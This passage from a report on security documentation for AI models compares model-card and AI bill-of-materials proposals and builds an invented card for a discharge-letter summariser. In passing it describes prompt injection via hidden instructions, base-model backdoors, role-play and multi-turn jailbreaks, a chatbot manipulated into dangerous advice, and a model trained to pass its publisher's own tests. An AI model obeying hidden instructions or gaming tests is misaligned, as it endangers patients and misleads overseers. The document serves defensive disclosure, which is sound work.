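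Loading a model can run code on the user's machine, so the user needs to know who published the model, exactly which files the card describes, what format the weights are in, and whether the repository includes code. If the weights come only as a pickle file, the user can convert them to a safer format on an isolated machine. If the user can't tell who published the weights, they shouldn't load them.

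Users need to know how a model behaves under attack before they decide what to connect it to. A model that obeys instructions hidden in a letter does limited harm if it can only write a summary for a doctor to check, but it could do a lot of harm if it can also send email. The model card should therefore include test results for this kind of attack and a list of known weaknesses. Users also need to know whether the training data included private records, because the model might reveal them.

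Anyone who builds on a model inherits most of its faults, so they need to know which models it was derived from, where its data came from, and what people have changed since the base model.

Suppose somebody then finds a backdoor in a popular base model. The hospital has to work out whether its own model descends from that base, whom to ask, and whether a fix is coming. For this it again needs the parent models and exact version, as well as a contact address and the publisher's policy on updates and withdrawal. Publishers can easily forget the address and the policy, since there may be no known flaw when they write the card.

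A customer of a closed model has no files to load but still makes the other three decisions, with less to go on.

### Three proposals

Appel proposes adding a tenth section, on security, to the original nine-section model card. It has five parts:

- a risk analysis, covering how sensitive the data is, how many people will have access, and what an attacker could gain;
- the sources of the training and test data, and whether anyone cleaned them;
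- measures taken to protect the model, such as inspecting it for tampering or adding a watermark;
- defences against people who try to copy the model or extract its data through queries;
- security tests and their results.

Neither of the other proposals has a field for attackers' motives. However, the publisher of a general model can't know what an attacker would gain from breaking into a particular hospital, so the hospital has to do most of that analysis itself. The part on copying and extraction includes limits on the number of queries, which a developer can enforce only on a model it hosts. Appel also suggests adding questions to dataset documentation, including whether anyone has successfully attacked the dataset before.

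Chae and colleagues' safety card for open-weight models is strongest on what they call heritage. It records the base model and checkpoint, any merging, every model whose answers served as training data or whose judgements shaped the new model's behaviour, and the proportion of training data that came from other models. A separate table shows the source of the model's safety training at each stage and whether people or another AI system provided the feedback.

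The safety card also covers how the model responds to harmful requests that are made directly, reworded, framed as role-play or spread over several turns. For derivatives, it includes a notice that the results apply only to one release. Anyone who modifies the model should update or replace the card. They may refer to the base model's card but not copy it word for word.

On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a system's parts. The G7 list has 50 elements in seven clusters. The Models cluster has 13, including the model's identifier, version, producer, hash, training methods and licence. The Security Properties cluster has four: the security controls in place, any certifications, a link to the producer's security contact file, and a link to a database of known vulnerabilities.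 Another cluster covers the whole system, including whether a service logs users' text or trains on it, which customers of closed models particularly need to know.

The working group states that the list's elements are "not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argues that a voluntary list can hardly serve as a baseline, and that some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for ordinary software, so this criticism comes from a supporter of the idea.

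The table compares the proposals by the facts that the four decisions require. Appel's column includes what the original model card already covers.

| Fact | Appel's expanded card | Chae and colleagues' safety card | G7 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher and contact | Yes | Contact and process for reporting flaws | Yes |
| Version and hash | Version only | Version only | Both |
| Parents | No separate field | Yes, in detail | Only within the model's description |
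| Data sources | Yes | Mainly data written by other models | Yes, in detail |
| File format and required code | No | No | Software the model depends on, but no file format |
| Security tests | Results, but no set conditions | Results with the number of tests, date and judge | Security measurements, but no conditions |
| Changes since the base | No | Yes | Training stages |
| Known weaknesses | General caveats | Yes, including what nobody tested | Yes, with a link to a database |
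| Updates and withdrawal | No | Date of the next review | No |

All three proposals omit the file format, one of the first things a user needs to know before loading a model. The G7 hash element can cover the weights, the model file or other files, so a supplier could hash only the weights and leave the chat template uncovered. The working group considered but rejected an element for how much a system can do without human approval. Chae and colleagues do record whether a model can run code, browse the web or open files.

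### How a card and an SBOM divide the work

An SBOM lets an organization quickly find which of its systems contain a particular component, which it could not do by reading model cards. If somebody reports a flaw in llama.cpp, the program that runs many GGUF models, a hospital with 40 AI systems can search their SBOMs and see within seconds which ones contain the affected version.

In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated the standard list of elements for ordinary software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) states that an SBOM should be complete enough that, if it does not list a faulty part, users can conclude that the newly reported flaw does not affect them. It adds no fields for AI, but mentions model cards as a possible source of extra information and refers readers to the G7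 list. It also allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code. A publisher might therefore leave out a chat template, so the hospital should ask for a list of every file.

A model card should help readers judge how a model behaves. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a bill of materials shows what a system is built from but cannot fully capture what it does at a particular moment. Two models with the same architecture, software and file format might differ greatly in how often they obey an instruction hidden in a letter. The card should report how often the model did so in testing, along with the test conditions and the uses the publisher advises against.

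The version, hashes and parent models belong in both documents. The hashes link the two to the same files, and a search for descendants of a faulty base model works only if the parents are listed in machine-readable form. The publisher should fill in both documents from one record so that they do not contradict each other, and issue new ones with every release.

Information about flaws changes too often to keep in either document, so both should link to the publisher's security advisories. The publisher might use an advisory to tell customers that a product contains a faulty component but does not use it dangerously, so they can avoid an unnecessary repair.

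Software flaws have shared reference numbers, known as CVEs, but there is no comparable system for faults in a model's behaviour. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. In its invented example, users get a health chatbot to give dangerous advice by asking about celebrities' wellness habits. The company gives the fault a number, ASH-2025-0142, tightens a filter and the chatbot's hidden instructions, and publishes a new version of the model card that lists the fault and the changes, so readers can compare it with the old one. Until a central body exists, each company would assign its own numbers, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit could overlap.

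### Nine fields

The four decisions lead to nine fields. The licence and the intended use also belong in a card, but the original model card already covers them.

| Field | Reason for including it | What differs between models |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher and contact | The user has to decide whom to trust, and may need to report a flaw | Fine-tuned: name everyone who changed the model, and what each of them did |
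| Exact version and hashes | The other entries are useless if they describe different files | Closed: give a dated version name, and state what the provider may change without renaming it |
| Parents | The model may have inherited their flaws | Fine-tuned: give the exact version of the base. All: name any model whose answers served as training data |
| Data sources | Poisoned text or private records may have come from them | Fine-tuned: describe the new data in detail and refer to the base's card for the rest |
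| File format and required code | Loading the model may run a program | Closed: state instead how the provider stores and uses customers' text |
| Security tests, with conditions | The results help the user decide what to connect the model to | Closed: state whether filters were on. Fine-tuned: test the finished copy and the base in the same way |
| Changes since the base | Each change may invalidate earlier tests | Fine-tuned only: include merging, quantization and edits to the chat template |
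| Known weaknesses | The user can guard against them | The same for all, including a list of what nobody has tested |
| Update and withdrawal policy | The user needs to know how long fixes will continue and how to hear about them | Open: explain how to warn people who already have copies. Closed: give the notice period before retirement. Fine-tuned: state how soon a fix to the base will follow |

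An empty field in a model card is ambiguous. CISA asks SBOM authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld, and model cards should do the same. If a supplier writes "unknown" for the base model's training data, the hospital learns that asking again would be pointless. If the supplier writes "withheld", the hospital can ask to see the information under a confidentiality agreement. For tests, "not done" is an equally useful third answer.

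Closed developers will probably write "withheld" in many of these fields. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest treat their training data and their models' ancestry as trade secrets, so these facts will often be missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep the fields, partly because a visible gap may pressure developers to fill it.

### A worked example

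This card describes an invented product, Wardnote, which summarises discharge letters. Every name and figure in it is made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Publisher and contact | Alder Clinical fine-tuned and quantized the model. Larch Labs made the base. Alder's security desk replies within two working days. |
| Exact version and hashes | Wardnote 1.3, 4-bit copy, 3 September 2026. The attached list gives a SHA-256 hash for every file except this card. |
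| Parents | Larch-8B-Chat, at the commit given in the SBOM. Another model, Quill 2, wrote 8,000 of the 12,000 training summaries, and doctors wrote the rest. |
| Data sources | 12,000 discharge letters from two hospitals, 2021 to 2024. Software removed patients' names. A clerk checked 500 letters and found a name in 3. Base model's data: withheld by Larch Labs. |
| File format and required code | GGUF. No other code in the repository. The chat template is inside the model file, and a readable copy is attached. |
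| Security tests | Alder's staff tested the 4-bit copy with its own template in August 2026 and read every answer. Hidden instructions: obeyed in 18 of 200 letters. Harmful requests: refused 231 of 300 (base model: 279 of 300). Memorised text: given the opening of 1,000 training letters, copied a further 30 tokens or more from 12. Backdoor scan: not done. |
| Changes since the base | LoRA adapter trained for three passes and merged into the base. Quantized to 4 bits. New chat template. |
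| Known weaknesses | Most likely to obey a hidden instruction that resembles a doctor's note. Sometimes leaves out allergies when a letter is longer than four pages. Not tested in languages other than English or with tools. |
| Update and withdrawal policy | Security fixes until the end of 2028. Email to all customers within five working days of confirming a serious flaw. New version within 60 days of a security fix to the base. Withdrawn versions stay listed, with the reason. |

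The hospital can base several decisions on this card. The model obeyed hidden instructions in 9% of the test letters, so the true rate for similar letters is probably between 5% and 14%. That rate is too high for a model that can send email or change prescriptions, but it may be acceptable if a doctor sees each summary beside the original letter. The clerk's check suggests that about 70 of the 12,000 training letters still contain a name, though the true number could easily be from 15 to 210. Because the model can recite some training text, the hospital should limit who can type questions into it. Nobody has scanned the model for backdoors, but the hospital has the weights and could pay someone to do it.

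The fall in refusals from 93% to 77% shows that one or more of Alder's changes weakened the safeguards. This matters little if the software accepts only discharge letters, but it matters more if staff can ask the model anything.

A weak entry for the same tests might read: "Wardnote has undergone extensive security testing and is robust against hidden instructions. Like all language models, it may occasionally produce harmful content." Alder could write this whether the model had obeyed 1 of the 200 hidden instructions or 100, so it wouldn't help the hospital decide anything.

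Even an entry with a figure can be too vague. The template by Chae and colleagues gives "Refuses 95% of direct requests" as an example. If the model refused 19 of 20 requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 75% to nearly 100%. If it refused 950 of 1,000, the range is about 93% to 96%. The template does have separate lines for the number of tests, the date and who judged the answers. But it also has tick boxes for claims such as resistance to role-play jailbreaks, and a tick has the same fault as Alder's weak entry.

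### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Appel acknowledges that a public card could help people plan attacks, particularly on models that anyone can download. The base model's name is the entry most likely to help them, but as explained earlier, leaving it out gives only weak protection. Most other entries are of little use to an attacker. Someone with Wardnote's weights can measure, without Alder's help, how often it obeys hidden instructions, and a hash or a withdrawal policy can't be used to break into a system.

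Publishing security details is riskier for closed models, because attackers can't test them in private. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest publishing a system's design, the test methods and a general description of each hazard. Developers would share the exact prompts that worked and the filter thresholds only with people they trust. The researchers cite open-source software, where openness led to faster fixes, although critics had predicted that publishing code would help attackers.

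The comparison with ordinary software only partly supports disclosure, because a fix to a base model does not reach its derivatives the way a software update reaches users. A publisher should therefore warn the makers of known derivatives before publishing details of a serious weakness.

A supplier can also write two versions of a card, one for customers and one for the public. Alder's customers need to know that Wardnote is easily fooled by text resembling a doctor's note, so they can check for such text in incoming letters. The public version could give just the overall rate and state that Alder is withholding the details.

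### False and missing entries

A model card may be inaccurate because its publisher lied or didn't know the facts. Appel expects that documentation writers will sometimes lack the information they need, which could lead to incomplete or false entries. Chae and colleagues warn of selective disclosure and of "safetywashing", in which a company appears safe by reporting measures that do little to improve safety. They also cite research on models from Hugging Face that found a significant gap between the performance publishers claimed and what independent users got.

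Some entries are much easier to check than others. Anyone can compute a file's hash or see its format. A specialist who has the weights of both models can compare Wardnote with its supposed base. Repeating the security tests takes more work. The data sources are the hardest to check, because even a hospital that contributed letters could not tell what else Alder had used.

A digital signature protects a card from tampering, but as CISA notes for SBOMs, confirming that a document is accurate requires other methods. The card should list the hashes of all the other files, and the publisher should then sign the whole folder so that the signature covers the card and the model together. The card cannot contain its own hash because adding the hash would change the card.

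Signing model cards would help against impostors like the account behind the fake Privacy Filter. If the impostor had copied a signed card, its hashes would not have matched the fake files, and editing the hashes would have invalidated the signature. A signed card also stops a supplier from later denying what it claimed. Friedman and Leiserson note that a difference between a product and its bill of materials can itself be a breach of contract. These benefits depend on somebody checking the signature, and there is little evidence yet of how often people would. Chae and colleagues leave signed cards to future work, while Sidhpurwala and colleagues include signing in their design but report no results.

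The evidence is strongest for including tests by outsiders. As described earlier, such tests contradicted DeepSeek's account of how close its V4 Pro model was to American models, and inventors' claims about tamper-resistant safeguards. A claim can therefore look reasonable but fail when somebody repeats the test. These cases cannot be used to estimate how often publishers' claims are wrong, because researchers tend to check the ones they doubt.

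Even a small repeat of the test can expose a large exaggeration. Suppose Alder reports that its model obeys 9% of hidden instructions when the true rate is 30%. If an outside tester tries 50 new letters, the model will obey about 15 of the instructions instead of the four or five that Alder's figure implies, and chance would very rarely produce so large a difference. The tester should write new letters because Alder could have trained the model to pass its own test. Telling a true rate of 9% from one of 12% would take thousands of letters.

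### Who will do the work

Many publishers leave their current cards half empty, so a longer card might have more blanks. Appel cites a 2020 survey of 146 software practitioners in which documentation commonly had errors and gaps, mainly because people lacked time to write it. Appel accepts that the proposed security section does not solve this.

A short list of required disclosures should help. Chae and colleagues, whose template runs to several pages, acknowledge the argument that too many can crowd out the useful ones. They reply that model cards are for technically capable readers, who cope with detail better than ordinary consumers. That may be true of readers at a software company, but a small hospital might have nobody who can interpret a table of training methods.

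A supplier should be able to fill in the fields for publisher, version, file format and immediate parent in a few minutes. The tests take more effort, but a supplier that has not done them can write "not done" in seconds, so the hospital knows what it would have to test for itself.

Software can fill in some of the model card. In the system that Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe, each stage of building a model saves a small data file with facts such as the version, test results and known hazards. A script combines these files with a template to produce a page for people and a version for machines. It can also produce separate cards for internal and public use. They have published proof-of-concept code, but no measurements of the cards' accuracy or the time the system saves.

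Appel reports that fully automatic methods often introduce errors and biases, and prefers interactive tools that help a person write the card, but considers a poor automatic card better than none. Automation probably works better for some of the card's fields than for others. A script can reliably copy a hash from a build record, but software that summarises a research paper may leave out an important limitation. Automatic copying also repeats any mistake in the original record, so if an engineer entered the wrong base model, every card that copies from that record will name the wrong parent.

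It is also unclear whether filling in a security section makes a model safer. Appel proposes an experiment in which an organisation requires some of its developers, but not others, to fill in the section, then runs the same attacks on both groups' systems. This would test whether writing about security leads developers to take more care. Testing whether the section helps readers make better decisions would require a separate experiment.

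Customers can make suppliers more willing to do the work. Friedman and Leiserson offer a sample contract clause that requires a supplier to keep an inventory of its models, datasets and software, detailed enough to assess quickly whether a new flaw affects the product. A hospital could add the nine fields to such a clause and make payment depend on them. It could also enforce part of the requirement with software. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest automatically blocking any system whose card lacks a security contact or lists a hazard but not what anyone has done about it.

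Judging by the history of ordinary SBOMs, a voluntary list can lead to firmer rules. The US government published its first list of minimum elements in 2021. By June 2026, according to Friedman and Leiserson, one company's tracker listed 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Software companies, security researchers and open-source developers took part in the open process that produced the US list, whereas experts from government agencies wrote the G7 list. Friedman and Leiserson therefore want a similarly open process for AI before any government makes a particular set of fields compulsory.
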